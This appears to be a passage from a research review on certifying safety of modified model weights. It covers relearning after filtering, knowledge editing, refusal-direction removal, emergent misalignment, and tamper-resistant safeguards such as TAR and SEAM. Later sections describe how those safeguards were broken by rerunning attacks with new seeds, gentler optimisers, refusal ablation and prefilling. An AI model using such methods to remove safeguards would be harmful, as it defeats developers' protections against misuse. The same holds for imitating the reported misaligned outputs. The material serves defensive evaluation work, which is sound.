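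The (0, 0) model wouldn't resist a real attacker. Someone who has the weights can set b to 1. Even changing both weights to 0.01 is enough, because each step then almost doubles them, and after seven steps the output is within 4% of x. The (0, 1) model is a bigger problem for a certificate, because it contains no information about the skill and still recovers it immediately.

As in Deeb and Roger's test, fine-tuning can't reveal a fact if the weights and the attacker's data together have zero mutual information with it. But this doesn't limit how quickly an attacker can teach a model facts the attacker already has, and O'Brien and colleagues' simulated attackers had the papers on which that study's test was based.

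Besides speed, rescaling can affect which units learn a feature. In *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks*, Wang (2026) studied small networks whose units all start with the same feature and make the same contribution to the output. If the weights are scaled alike across units, all the units learn the target feature and share it equally. If one unit has a much larger output weight relative to its input weights, and the others have the opposite imbalance, that unit learns the feature alone and the others' contributions vanish. Both networks end up computing the same function.

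Rosati and colleagues also tried rescaling on a very small language model that they had trained to forget two categories of news. The model relearned them in 280 steps before rescaling and in 25 after, even though the attacker could choose the best of three learning rates each time. This was a single run, but it compares two versions of the same model that give identical answers.

### The Deep Ignorance models, rescaled

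Rosati and colleagues then fine-tuned all the weights of the unfiltered and strong-filter models from *Deep Ignorance* on 1,172 WMDP biology questions, four at a time, for 293 updates. They held back another 100 questions for testing. They used only plain gradient descent, with one learning rate. The results are averages over three runs that differed only in the order of the questions.

| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-back questions | Median updates to reach 60% on training questions |
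|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled with α = 8 | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled with α = 1/24 | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

Rescaling removed the filtered model's disadvantage on the training questions. Rescaling the unfiltered model in the opposite direction made it learn more slowly than the filtered one, although its weights still held everything it had learned from the hazardous documents. Rosati and colleagues conclude that O'Brien and colleagues' results are "simply artifacts of the parameterization", and that this kind of filtering "may have little to no tamper-resistance effect" after accounting for scaling.

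The experiment doesn't support such a strong conclusion. It compares a filtered model rescaled to learn faster with an unfiltered model at its original scale. Rosati and colleagues report no run in which they tried to speed up the unfiltered model, and if α = 8 helps that model too, the gap may reappear. Under plain gradient descent, rescaling with α = 8 has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by 64 for the key weights and dividing it by 64 for the query weights, so the comparison is rather like tuning the attack for only one of the models.

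The slowed unfiltered model shows that a developer could make a model look tamper-resistant without removing anything, but an attacker could reverse the rescaling in one pass over the file. Rosati and colleagues found a similar effect in another experiment, where they trained one block of weights on top of a frozen language model and shrank the signal feeding that block to 2% of its size. Recovery then took 306 updates instead of one. They note that raising the learning rate to compensate, here by a factor of 2,500, exactly restores the original speed.

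The results are also less dramatic on the held-back questions, where rescaling closed about 9 of the 15 percentage points between the filtered and unfiltered models. With only 100 questions, chance alone can easily move a score by 5 points, so it isn't clear whether the remaining 6-point gap is real. Accuracy on the training questions is less noisy, but it partly measures how well the model memorised them.

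The attack was also very different from the one in *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues trained on scientific papers for 10,000 steps, while Rosati and colleagues trained on the test's own questions for 293 steps. To show that the original result was an artefact, someone would have to repeat the 10,000-step attack on both models, with the best scaling and learning rate for each. This would be well worth doing, because an attacker can try any scaling and O'Brien and colleagues tested only one. They acknowledge that stronger attacks than theirs probably exist.

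Elsewhere, Rosati and colleagues draw a narrower conclusion, that mutual information alone can't certify slow recovery. Their proofs establish this, and the two-weight model is enough to show it. They describe it as a limit on certification, "not on the usefulness of unlearning or filtering", and say that their findings on the *Deep Ignorance* models apply to these runs and this budget. This narrower conclusion is the better reading of the paper. Filtering may slow attackers down, but a developer has to show this by attacking the model, and the result covers only attacks roughly as good as the ones tried, or weaker.

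### The lead author's second thoughts

The *Deep Ignorance* team doesn't appear to have published a reply to Rosati and colleagues. O'Brien (2026), who led the work, did write on the forum LessWrong in autumn 2026 that filtering alone is "insufficient" for open-weight safety, because attackers can still fine-tune a model on the missing material or put that material in the prompt. He worried that companies were treating filtering as a robust solution and that his own paper had painted "a too rosy picture". The post doesn't mention rescaling.

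O'Brien now gives the open-book weakness more weight because models have become more useful. The 2025 paper played it down in a footnote, on the grounds that a person who can find the right documents could read them without a model's help. O'Brien now considers this a mistake that came from thinking of models as chatbots. He can write code himself, but says he still gets "tremendous uplift" from AI agents that run his experiments around the clock. A filtered model that can act on documents it is given might help an attacker in the same way. In his view, a robust defence would have to stop a model both from learning the dangerous material and from reasoning about it in the prompt, and nobody yet knows how to build one.

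## Small and local edits to the weights

Retraining a model without certain documents changes nearly every weight. At the opposite extreme, a developer who wants to correct or delete one fact edits a single matrix in a single layer. The developer can then truthfully say that more than 99% of the weights are unchanged, but a small change to the weights can still cause a large change in behaviour. Some edits leave most other answers alone, while others of the same form change how a model behaves on almost every subject.

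### Rewriting one fact

The best-known editing method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Each layer of a language model contains a small network that turns the incoming activations into a list of numbers k and then multiplies k by a matrix W. Meng and colleagues treat W as a lookup table. The "key" k identifies a subject, such as the Space Needle, and the "value" Wk carries what the model recalls about it. To move the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris, ROME takes three steps:

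1. It runs the model on short random texts that end with the subject's name, and averages the keys at the last token of the name. The average is k*.
2. It searches for a value v* that makes the model name Paris as the city. A penalty keeps the model's continuation of "The Space Needle is a" close to what it was before.
3. It replaces W with W + (v* − Wk*) × (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*), where the matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes how keys usually vary.

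The added term is a column of numbers times a row of numbers, which makes it a matrix of rank one. In GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, the column has 1,600 entries and the row has 6,400. Their product is added to a matrix of about 10 million weights, under 1% of the model.

Multiplying the new matrix by k* gives exactly v*. For any other key k, the layer's output moves by (v* − Wk*) × s, where

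s = (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*).

The number s measures how much the two keys overlap. It is 1 for the Space Needle and 0 for a subject whose key doesn't overlap with the Space Needle's at all. At s = 0.1, the output moves a tenth of the way towards the new value. The edit therefore affects another subject less when its key differs more from the edited one. Only the penalty in step 2 protects other facts about the Space Needle, because the layer outputs roughly v* whenever the name comes up, whether the question is about the city or the architect.

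Researchers who edit models use "locality" to mean that unrelated answers stay the same. This is a claim about outputs, and it is easy to confuse with the claim that the developer touched only a few weights. Meng and colleagues' own results separate the two. They built a dataset called CounterFact from 21,919 false statements, and checked whether an edited model preferred the new answer to the old one. They also asked about neighbouring subjects, for which the old answer was still right. These are the results for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights:

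| Model | Prefers the new answer | Prefers it when the prompt is rephrased | Keeps the right answer for neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| One layer fine-tuned on the new fact | 100.0% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

Fine-tuning and ROME each changed one layer, so their edits to the weights were equally local. But fine-tuning also gave nearly all the neighbours the new answer, while ROME affected few of them.

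The claim about weights is unusually easy to check for ROME, because its edit adds a multiple of the same row vector to every row of W. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that this pattern can help someone with access to the weights identify which layer was edited and what kind of fact was changed.

### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose which layers to edit. They scrambled the subject's name in a prompt so that the model no longer gave the correct answer, then restored the original activations at one place at a time. The places where this brought the answer back were, on average, in the middle layers, and edits there worked well. These results seemed to show that ROME works because it changes the weights that hold the fact.

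Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this by tracing 652 facts that GPT-J stated correctly and editing each one at nine layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%. At the layer ROME normally edits, the facts that tracing placed there most strongly were slightly harder to edit, with a correlation of −0.13.

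ROME succeeded more than 96% of the time at every layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But the result also held for fine-tuning methods and for related tasks, including erasing a fact instead of replacing it. Tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation in any of these cases. Hase and colleagues suggest that information about a subject builds up over many layers, so an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. They tested only short factual prompts and two fairly small models.

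If they are right, a successful edit at one layer is not evidence that the fact was stored there. It is also not evidence that the old fact is gone, since the layers that contributed it may be unchanged.

### Deleted facts that come back

Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, looked for remnants of deleted facts. They chose to edit the weights because they thought a direct edit should protect against both future prompts and attackers who have the weights. They deleted single facts with ROME and similar methods, then counted an attack as successful if the deleted answer was among its 20 candidates, since someone looking for a phone number could try all 20.

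An attacker with the weights recovered the answer 38% of the time by reading the model's intermediate activations, which still held traces of it even though the final output gave it a probability of zero. An attacker who could only send queries succeeded 29% of the time by rephrasing the question. The attackers had twenty guesses, so when the answer was a country, they would sometimes have guessed it by chance even if the model had never learned the fact. Guessing a phone number by chance is much less likely.

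Patil and colleagues found that extending the deletion to the intermediate activations cut the success rate of the attack on those activations from 38% to 2.4%. The defence did worse against attacks it wasn't designed for, including rephrasing the question. Training the edit on rephrased questions didn't stop the rephrasing attack unless the edit was strong enough to damage the model's other knowledge. They found no defence that worked against every attack, even though they were deleting only one fact at a time.

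### Knock-on effects

An edit should also change some of the model's other answers. If an edit adds a sibling for Prince, the model should also name Prince as that person's sibling, but its answer about Prince's mother should stay the same. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tests both kinds of answer across thousands of edits. It counts only edits that worked and questions the model could answer beforehand. ROME's results on GPT-2 XL for four of the six tests are below.

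| Test | Example, after adding a sibling for Prince | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Logical consequence | The new sibling's sibling is Prince | 26.5% |
| Edited fact as the first step | The profession of Prince's sibling | 37.9% |
| Edited fact as the last step | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records | 37.7% |
| Other facts about the subject | Prince's mother is the same as before | 37.6% |

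The last row is the most worrying for a claim of locality, because the model had answered all these questions correctly and lost more than 60% of the answers, none of which should have changed. On neighbouring subjects, Meng and colleagues had found that ROME lowered this model's score only from 78% to 75%. Part of the gap comes from the measures, since Meng and colleagues compared the probabilities of two given answers while Cohen and colleagues had the model write one. But the formula for s also predicts a gap of this kind, because ROME changes the value for the subject itself and leaves the values for other subjects mostly unchanged.

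Edits that failed to spread usually still changed the model's answers. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 of ROME's failures on LLaMA, a 7-billion-weight model from Meta, and found that the model kept its old answer in about a fifth of them. In 45% it declined to answer, for example by calling the matter a mystery, and in the rest it gave a wrong or unrelated answer. Putting the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that" scored 29 percentage points higher than ROME on this model, without changing any weights.

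Later methods have reduced one part of the problem. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) distinguishes questions that end with the edited fact, where the model only has to repeat its training, from questions that use the fact as an intermediate step. On 213 questions of the second kind per model, fine-tuning and an earlier editing method answered about 30% correctly. A new method did better than the unedited model did on the same chains using its original knowledge. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) finds that success on such questions depends heavily on how well the base model combines facts in general. A poor result may therefore be partly due to the base model and not only to the edit.

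### Stricter tests of edits

Most published success rates for editing came from a lenient test called teacher forcing. The tester fed the model the correct answer one token at a time and checked whether it predicted each next token. Even if the model would have gotten the first token wrong, it received the correct one before predicting the second. The tester also cut off the output at the length of the correct answer, which hid anything false the model would have added.

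Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, let models write their answers freely and had another model judge them. On real questions that Llama-2-7b-chat had got wrong before editing, six editing methods succeeded 38.5% of the time on average, compared with about 96% in the usual tests. ROME scored 58.5% and GRACE scored 1.2%. After 1,000 edits in a row, success dropped to about 10%. Single edits did little harm to unrelated answers by the standard measure of locality.

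That measure also has problems. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) changed 2,000 facts at once in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and compared its predictions on unrelated questions before and after. MEMIT, an extension of ROME, spreads its changes over several layers, and PMET is a related method. The right-hand column shows how often the edits left the most probable next token after the question unchanged.

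| Dataset and method | Standard locality score | Same most probable token |
|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, unedited | 89.3% | 100% |
| CounterFact, MEMIT | 87.7% | 76.8% |
| CounterFact, PMET | 83.9% | 61.2% |
| ZsRE, unedited | 38.6% | 100% |
| ZsRE, MEMIT | 43.3% | 46.0% |
| ZsRE, PMET | 47.8% | 13.1% |

On ZsRE, a set of factual questions, PMET raised the standard score while changing the model's first token on 87% of unrelated questions. The standard score compares the model's answers with reference answers, not with its answers before the edit, and the unedited model matched the reference on only about a third of the questions. Liu and colleagues' alternative, which counts changes in the first token, probably overstates how much knowledge the edits disturbed, because a model that begins with "MIT" instead of "Massachusetts" has changed its first token but not its answer. Some of the change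 may also come from the edited model picking up the dataset's terse style. Even so, the edits affected far more than the standard score suggests.

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) looks for side effects without deciding beforehand what to measure. One language model reads pairs of longer answers and proposes a difference between the original and the altered model. Another then tries to use that description to tell new answers apart without being told which model wrote them. After knowledge editing, about 37 of 50 proposed differences held up on one set of prompts and 41 of 135 on another, including shifts in topic and ethical outlook. The differences were mild, with the second model ranking a pair of answers correctly about 71% of the time on the first set and about 63% on the second,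 where guessing gives 50%.

### Narrow changes with wide effects

These edits all target particular facts, but other changes of similar size affect a model's general behavior. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights. In each model's activations, which have thousands of dimensions, they found one direction that largely controlled whether the model refused. Removing that direction made the models comply with many kinds of harmful requests, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones. Their other abilities hardly changed. Later work found more directions that affect refusal, so "single" may be too strong, but the practical result has held up, and people have removed refusals from many open models and shared them.

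This finding is a problem for anyone who relies on ordinary tests to show that a modified model is still safe. A developer could truthfully report that the modified model scores the same on general knowledge, mathematics and programming, even though it no longer refuses anything.

A narrow set of training examples can also have wide effects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code, without any warning to the user. On a chosen set of questions unrelated to code, the resulting model gave disturbing answers about 20% of the time, such as malicious advice or the claim that AI should enslave humans. The original model almost never did. The effect disappeared when the users in the training data explained that they needed the insecure code for a security class. The code was the same, so the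 wider effect apparently depended on the intention behind it.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues, in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), produced the effect with much smaller changes. They trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice, and got broad misalignment in models with as few as half a billion weights. In one experiment they froze all the original weights and trained a single rank-one addition to one matrix, the same form of change that ROME makes.

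Rank-one edits can have very different effects depending on the choice of v. Adding u × vᵀ to a matrix adds u × (v·k) to its output for key k, so the change is always along u, but its size depends on k. ROME sets v so that v·k is large for one subject and close to zero for most others. Fine-tuning does not restrict v in this way, and if it produces a v for which v·k is sizeable on nearly every input, the layer pushes the model in direction u whatever the conversation is about.

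Turner and Soligo's group later asked why training doesn't produce a model that gives bad advice only about medicine. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (2025), they trained such a model by penalising changes in its behaviour on other subjects. They found that the broadly misaligned solution fitted the training data better for a given size of weight change. In these experiments, keeping the weight change as small as possible would therefore have made the broad effect more likely.

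The effect can also be reversed with little training. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) reported that fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored a misaligned model's good behaviour. If such quick recovery is interpreted as it is in relearning attacks, it suggests that the original behaviour had been suppressed rather than removed.

### When distance limits behaviour

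The distance between two sets of weights can limit the difference in their outputs only when combined with a measure of how sensitive the outputs are to the weights. In the two-weight model f(x) = abx, now with a = 1,000 and b = 0.001, f(1) = 1. Moving b by 0.001 changes f(1) by 1, either doubling it or reducing it to zero, even though the weight vector has moved by only a millionth of its length.

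A Lipschitz bound supplies the missing number, K, with a proof that for every input in a stated set, the output changes by at most K times the distance the weights move. In the example, if only b changes and x lies between −1 and 1, K is 1,000. A move of 0.001 could change the output by as much as 1, but a move of 0.000001 could change it by at most 0.001. For a model that scores several possible answers, the preferred answer can't change if it leads the next one by more than 2K times the distance. Distance is informative when someone has proved, for the inputs that matter, a value of K small enough to rule out such a change. A large distance doesn't imply a large change in output, as Wang's shuffle of hidden units showed.

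Language models write answers one token at a time, so the effects of a small edit can accumulate over a long answer. Even if a bound guarantees that an edit shifts at most 0.1% of the probability at each token, the probability that the edit changes a 500-token answer can reach 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%.

Bernstein, Vahdat and colleagues (2020), in *On the distance between two neural networks and the stability of learning*, derived a bound that treats each layer separately. For a plain network of L layers, where layer k has weight matrix W_k and changes by ΔW_k, the relative change in the output is at most

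(βκ²/α)^L × [(1 + ‖ΔW₁‖/‖W₁‖) × … × (1 + ‖ΔW_L‖/‖W_L‖) − 1].

Here ‖W‖ is the length of the matrix W when its entries are treated as a single vector. The function between layers scales a signal, or the difference between two signals, by at least α and at most β. The constant κ limits how unevenly the matrices, and the changes to them, stretch different directions.

The limit compounds across layers because each layer receives the altered output of the one before. If βκ²/α is 1, its best possible value, and every layer changes by 1%, the limit is 2% for two layers, 17% for 16 and 170% for 100. If βκ²/α is 2, the limit for 16 layers is 65,536 times as high, which is too high to be useful. The theorem also requires each change to affect every direction at least a little. A rank-one change affects only one direction, so the theorem doesn't cover ROME or the rank-one addition that made models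 misaligned.

By this measure, the change in the two-weight example isn't small, because b changed by 100% of its value. The bound allows the output to change by 100%, and the output does change by that much.

Bernstein and colleagues tested whether real networks are this sensitive, which an upper limit can't show. They trained networks with 2 and 16 layers to recognise handwritten digits, then shifted every layer by the same relative amount. The error grew roughly exponentially with the size of the shift in the deeper network and much more slowly in the shallower one.

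### A change of less than 2%

Alkhatib and colleagues ran a more direct test on five image classifiers. They flipped the sign of randomly chosen weights only in the first layer, kept the total change below 2% of the length of the model's full weight vector, and measured accuracy on 5,000 images. The fourth column below is calculated from the share of signs flipped and isn't in their paper. Flipping a fraction p of the signs changes a layer by about 2√p of its length.

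| Model | Signs flipped in first layer | Change relative to whole model | Change relative to first layer | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2% | 1.31% | about 28% | 19.5 |
| RepVGG-A2 | 20% | 1.72% | about 89% | 71.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | 15% | 1.99% | about 77% | 11.9 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 50% | 1.56% | about 141% | 81.9 |
| EffNet-B0 | 5% | 1.81% | about 45% | 15.3 |

ConvNeXt-T's accuracy fell to about 1%. Flipping half the signs in the first layer makes it unrelated to the original, so the other layers, though unchanged, received scrambled input.

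Alkhatib and colleagues conclude that small changes to the weights are "simply not behaviorally small". This is less surprising given the fourth column, which shows that the changes were small only in comparison with all the layers they hadn't touched. A developer who says that a model's weights moved by less than 2% is using the same measure, and the test shows that a model can fail almost completely after a change that small. Measuring the change layer by layer is better but still unreliable. The two models with the largest first-layer changes lost the most accuracy, but ViT-B/16 lost the least despite a first-layer change of about 77%.

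They also added random noise to every weight. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 cut ResNet-50's accuracy from 81% to 32%, and noise of 0.002 cut RepVGG-A2's from 77% to almost nothing. For each model, they reported the lowest noise level from a coarse list that lowered its accuracy by at least ten points, so these examples show how fragile a network can be rather than how a typical change affects it. By contrast, when Chen and colleagues added noise to a language model, it kept almost all its knowledge of cybersecurity.

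## Safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, so its developer has to consider more than its outputs at release. Several research groups have tried to build models so that harmful fine-tuning either fails or ruins them. These groups make a claim about the outputs of every model that a specified kind of attacker could make from the released weights. The best-known method, TAR, withstood most of the attacks its developers tried, but other researchers soon broke it, in some cases by rerunning the same attacks.

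### A worst case over attacks

Suppose an attack a turns the released weights θ into new weights a(θ). Let H measure how harmful a model is, and U how useful it is for everything else. For a given class of attacks, the worst case is

W(θ) = the largest H(a(θ)) among attacks a in the class for which U(a(θ)) > u,

and the developer claims that W(θ) ≤ h. The condition on U excludes attacks that leave a model willing to answer but too damaged to help anyone.

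*Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal definition along these lines, which averages harm and usefulness over the randomness in the attacker's data and training. An attack that works one time in five may therefore count as a failure, even though a real attacker could run it five times and keep the best result.

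The two lockpicking models show how much W depends on the class of attacks. Suppose the limit h is ten answers. If attackers can only ask questions, both models meet it. If attackers can train on three of the answers, only model B does, and if they can train on the whole manual, neither does.

Whether a safeguard survives fine-tuning also depends on the attacker's optimiser (the rule that turns slopes into weight changes). The two-weight network that starts at (0, 0) withstands any number of ordinary training steps, but an attacker can train it after changing a weight by hand.

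The claim must also specify how much data and compute the attacker has, because with enough of both an attacker could train a harmful model from scratch. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, say that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make undoing them difficult. Certified deletion doesn't require a limit on the attacker's resources, but it limits a model's behaviour only relative to a retrained model under the same attack. A worst-case claim sets an absolute limit on behaviour but covers fewer attackers.

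One successful attack refutes a claim that a safeguard withstands a class of attacks, but no number of failed attacks can rule out a better one in that class. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, compare this to how safes are rated. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe resists an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, and doesn't cover other tools or longer attempts.

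### How TAR trains against simulated attacks

TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, comes from Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They assume an attacker who holds the weights and can fine-tune for perhaps 500 steps. They exclude prompt attacks, and also attackers who could spend a significant fraction of the compute used for pre-training. The method rehearses the attack during training:

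1. The developer first applies an ordinary safeguard. For hazardous knowledge, this one pushes the model's activations on hazardous text towards random vectors, much as RMU does.
2. The program copies the current weights and fine-tunes the copy for 64 steps, using an attack drawn from a fixed set.
3. It measures how well the attacked copy handles hazardous text, and computes the change in weights that would make the copy do worse.
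4. It computes a second change from harmless text, which keeps prediction errors low and holds the activations close to what they were after step 1.
5. It applies both changes to the weights from before the attack, then goes back to step 2. The hazardous-knowledge models went round this loop 750 times.

In symbols, TAR looks for weights that minimise

λ₁ × (average loss after a simulated attack) + λ₂ × (loss of usefulness),

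where a low loss after the attack means that the safeguard held. In the hazard experiments, λ₁ was 3 or 4 and λ₂ was 1.

In step 5, TAR approximates the attack as a fixed shift added to the weights, so it can apply the change computed for the attacked copy directly to the original. An exact calculation would trace how a small change in the starting weights alters all 64 steps of the attack, which may not be feasible. The formula also averages over the simulated attacks, whereas the claim is about the worst one.

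The loss in step 3 rewards high entropy, which means predictions spread evenly over the possible next tokens. With this loss, the defence eventually held along the whole simulated attack. Tamirisa and colleagues had first tried the more obvious option of rewarding large prediction errors on hazardous text, but the errors grew very large in the first few steps of the simulated attack and stayed low in later ones, so the attacker recovered quickly.

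They tested the result on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 26 fine-tuning attacks for biology and 24 each for chemistry and cybersecurity. The attacks differed in data, optimiser, learning rate and length. The table shows accuracy on WMDP, where random guessing gives 25%. The last column shows accuracy on general-knowledge questions outside the subject.

| Subject | Unprotected model | RMU, average after attacks | TAR before attacks | TAR, average after attacks | Other knowledge, without and with TAR |
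|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 64.9% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 46.0% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 42.2% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

This was a large improvement on RMU, though it lowered the model's score on other knowledge by about 11 points, compared with less than two for RMU. A version meant to preserve refusals did less well. After fine-tuning, jailbreaks succeeded against it a little over 60% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

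The averages are a poor guide to the worst case. If 25 attacks left accuracy at 25% and one restored it to 70%, the average would still be below 27%. Tamirisa and colleagues do report that robustness varied for some learning rates and for parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Qi and colleagues point out that one parameter-efficient attack had already largely broken TAR in the original results, and that Tamirisa and colleagues did not emphasize this in their security claims. They also count 20 of the biology attacks they examined as variants of one method on one dataset.

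### SEAM and models that destroy themselves

The condition on usefulness means that a developer can also meet the claim if any attack that makes the model harmful also makes it useless. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) introduces SEAM, which aims for this.

Let g_h be the slope of the model's error on harmful answers with respect to its weights, and g_b the slope of its error on ordinary ones. An attacker's training step of size η changes the weights by −η × g_h, which to a first approximation changes the error on ordinary answers by −η × (g_h · g_b). SEAM trains the model so that the two slopes point in opposite directions. This makes g_h · g_b negative, so every step that reduces the error on harmful answers increases the error on ordinary ones.

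Two more terms support this one. The first raises the error on harmful answers before release, so an attacker needs more training steps and does more damage to the model along the way. The second trains the model to refuse harmful requests, which Wang and colleagues found was also the better way to keep the model useful. Directly optimising the opposition between slopes would require second derivatives, which take too much computation for a large model, so the team estimates them by comparing slopes at slightly shifted weights.

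They report that light attacks on the resulting models produce little harmful behaviour and heavy ones make the models collapse. However, the mechanism depends on narrow conditions. The slopes oppose each other at the released weights, but both change as an attacker moves away from those weights. The calculation also assumes that the attacker trains only on harmful answers.

### Running TAR's attacks again

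Qi and colleagues ran three of the original attacks on the published TAR model for biology, using the original code and five random seeds per attack. According to the TAR paper, two of these attacks had failed completely and the third had raised accuracy to about 45%. In the reruns, the best result for each attack was above 60%, close to the unprotected model's score. The published figures were within the range of the reruns, but results varied with the seed, and an attacker can keep trying new seeds.

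The attacks succeeded more consistently when a widely used training program replaced the original one. Qi and colleagues traced part of TAR's resistance to the start of training, when very large gradients changed the weights so much that the model was damaged. An attack that began more gently avoided this damage and recovered most of the hazard score every time. TAR had apparently trained the model to disrupt the fine-tuning runs simulated during its training, and it protected less well against others.

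The hazardous knowledge was also still in the model. Fine-tuning on only the harmless text that TAR was meant to preserve largely restored the hazard score, much as fine-tuning on retained pictures restored forgotten ones in Siddiqui and colleagues' image classifiers. An earlier TAR model showed this knowledge without fine-tuning. It scored at chance on the standard test, but above 45% when the same questions came in its usual chat format and a person or another model graded its written answers. The second version fixed this but became oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

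Qi and colleagues examined a claim of resistance to as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. The TAR paper, in the text that describes 26 attacks, claims resistance to hundreds of steps.

### Longer training, and no training at all

Two papers from May 2026 changed different parts of the attack class. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) varied the attacker's budget. They first sorted fifteen defences, including TAR and SEAM, by the attacker each one assumes. Some guard against weight or activation changes up to a certain size. Some, like TAR, guard against a short simulated attack, and some, like SEAM, tie progress on harmful training to damage to the model. Others try to remove useful structure from the activations on harmful text. Every defence assumes a limited attacker, but nothing enforces that limit after release.

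They then built six of the other defences, one at a time, into four open models of 7 to 8 billion weights, and fine-tuned each resulting model on 9,000 harmful examples for three passes at each of three learning rates. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. The average rise in harmfulness was 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A model counts as "more harmful than at release" even if its harmfulness rose by only 0.022, so the comparison with unprotected models is stronger evidence against the defences. At the highest learning rate, the six defended versions of Llama-3.1 ended between 0.515 and 0.527, and the unprotected one at 0.528. In most runs, harmfulness also rose during the first pass over the data, at about the same point as in the unprotected model. Many of these defences therefore seem to have offered little resistance from the start, although the paper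 presents its results as the erosion of resistance under longer training.

The one exception was a defence called VAA, which kept Zephyr, one of the four models, below 0.07 throughout. But VAA had already reduced Zephyr's score on ordinary tests from 0.664 to 0.425 before any attack, so part of the model's safety may come from damage to its general abilities. Zloczower and colleagues add that the attack was limited to three passes, so even this result doesn't prove that the defence is durable.

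In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) trained their own TAR and SEAM versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them against two widely used attacks that involve no fine-tuning. One edits the weights to remove the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues identified. The other, prefilling, makes the model continue from a compliant opening. The table shows the share of harmful requests from one benchmark that succeeded.

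| Model | No attack | Prefilling | Refusal direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 13% | 20% | 85% |
| SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% |
| TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% |

The last column counts a request as successful if any of 96 variants of the edit worked. With only ten variants, chosen in advance, the success rate was 70% for SEAM and 15% for TAR, so SEAM's failure doesn't depend on trying all 96. TAR held up better here, although the paper's figures for TAR on a second benchmark conflict.

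These results don't strictly refute the claims made for either method, which covered only attacks that use fine-tuning. But removing a refusal direction takes less effort than fine-tuning, and anyone with the weights can do it, so resistance to fine-tuning alone gives a developer little reason to release a model. Kuo and colleagues added this edit to the defences' training, which lowered the success rates by 10 to 20%.

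### TamperBench

Published defences are hard to compare because their developers choose different attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides a common test that comes close to the definition of W. For each pair of model and attack, a program tries 40 settings and keeps the one that makes the model most harmful while lowering its score on a test of knowledge and reasoning by no more than 10%. The paper reports nine attacks on 21 open models with up to 8 billion weights. Five of these models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with built-in defences, including TAR, and all five used weights released by the defences' developers.

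TamperBench ranks models by their worst result over all nine attacks, which estimates W, and by their average over the malicious attacks, which gives a sense of how long an attacker would have to search. Worst-case harmfulness exceeded 0.74 out of 1 for all 21 models, with or without a defence. The most severe attack was usually "jailbreak-tuning", which fine-tunes a model on harmful examples written as jailbreaks. Whether assistant training made a model easier or harder to tamper with depended on the model family, with opposite results for Llama-3 and Qwen3.

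Measured harmfulness depends on how much lost usefulness is allowed. When Hossain and colleagues raised the limit from 10% to 20%, harmfulness rose further, especially for two small Qwen3 models. With no limit, some models looked very harmful but had lost much of the ability that would make them dangerous.

A search over 360 settings per model can miss the worst attack, so these figures are lower limits on W, and the negative verdict is the safer conclusion. The TAR result doesn't repeat the original test, because TamperBench measures compliance with harmful requests, while TAR's better results concerned hazardous knowledge.

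### Slowing training by increasing curvature

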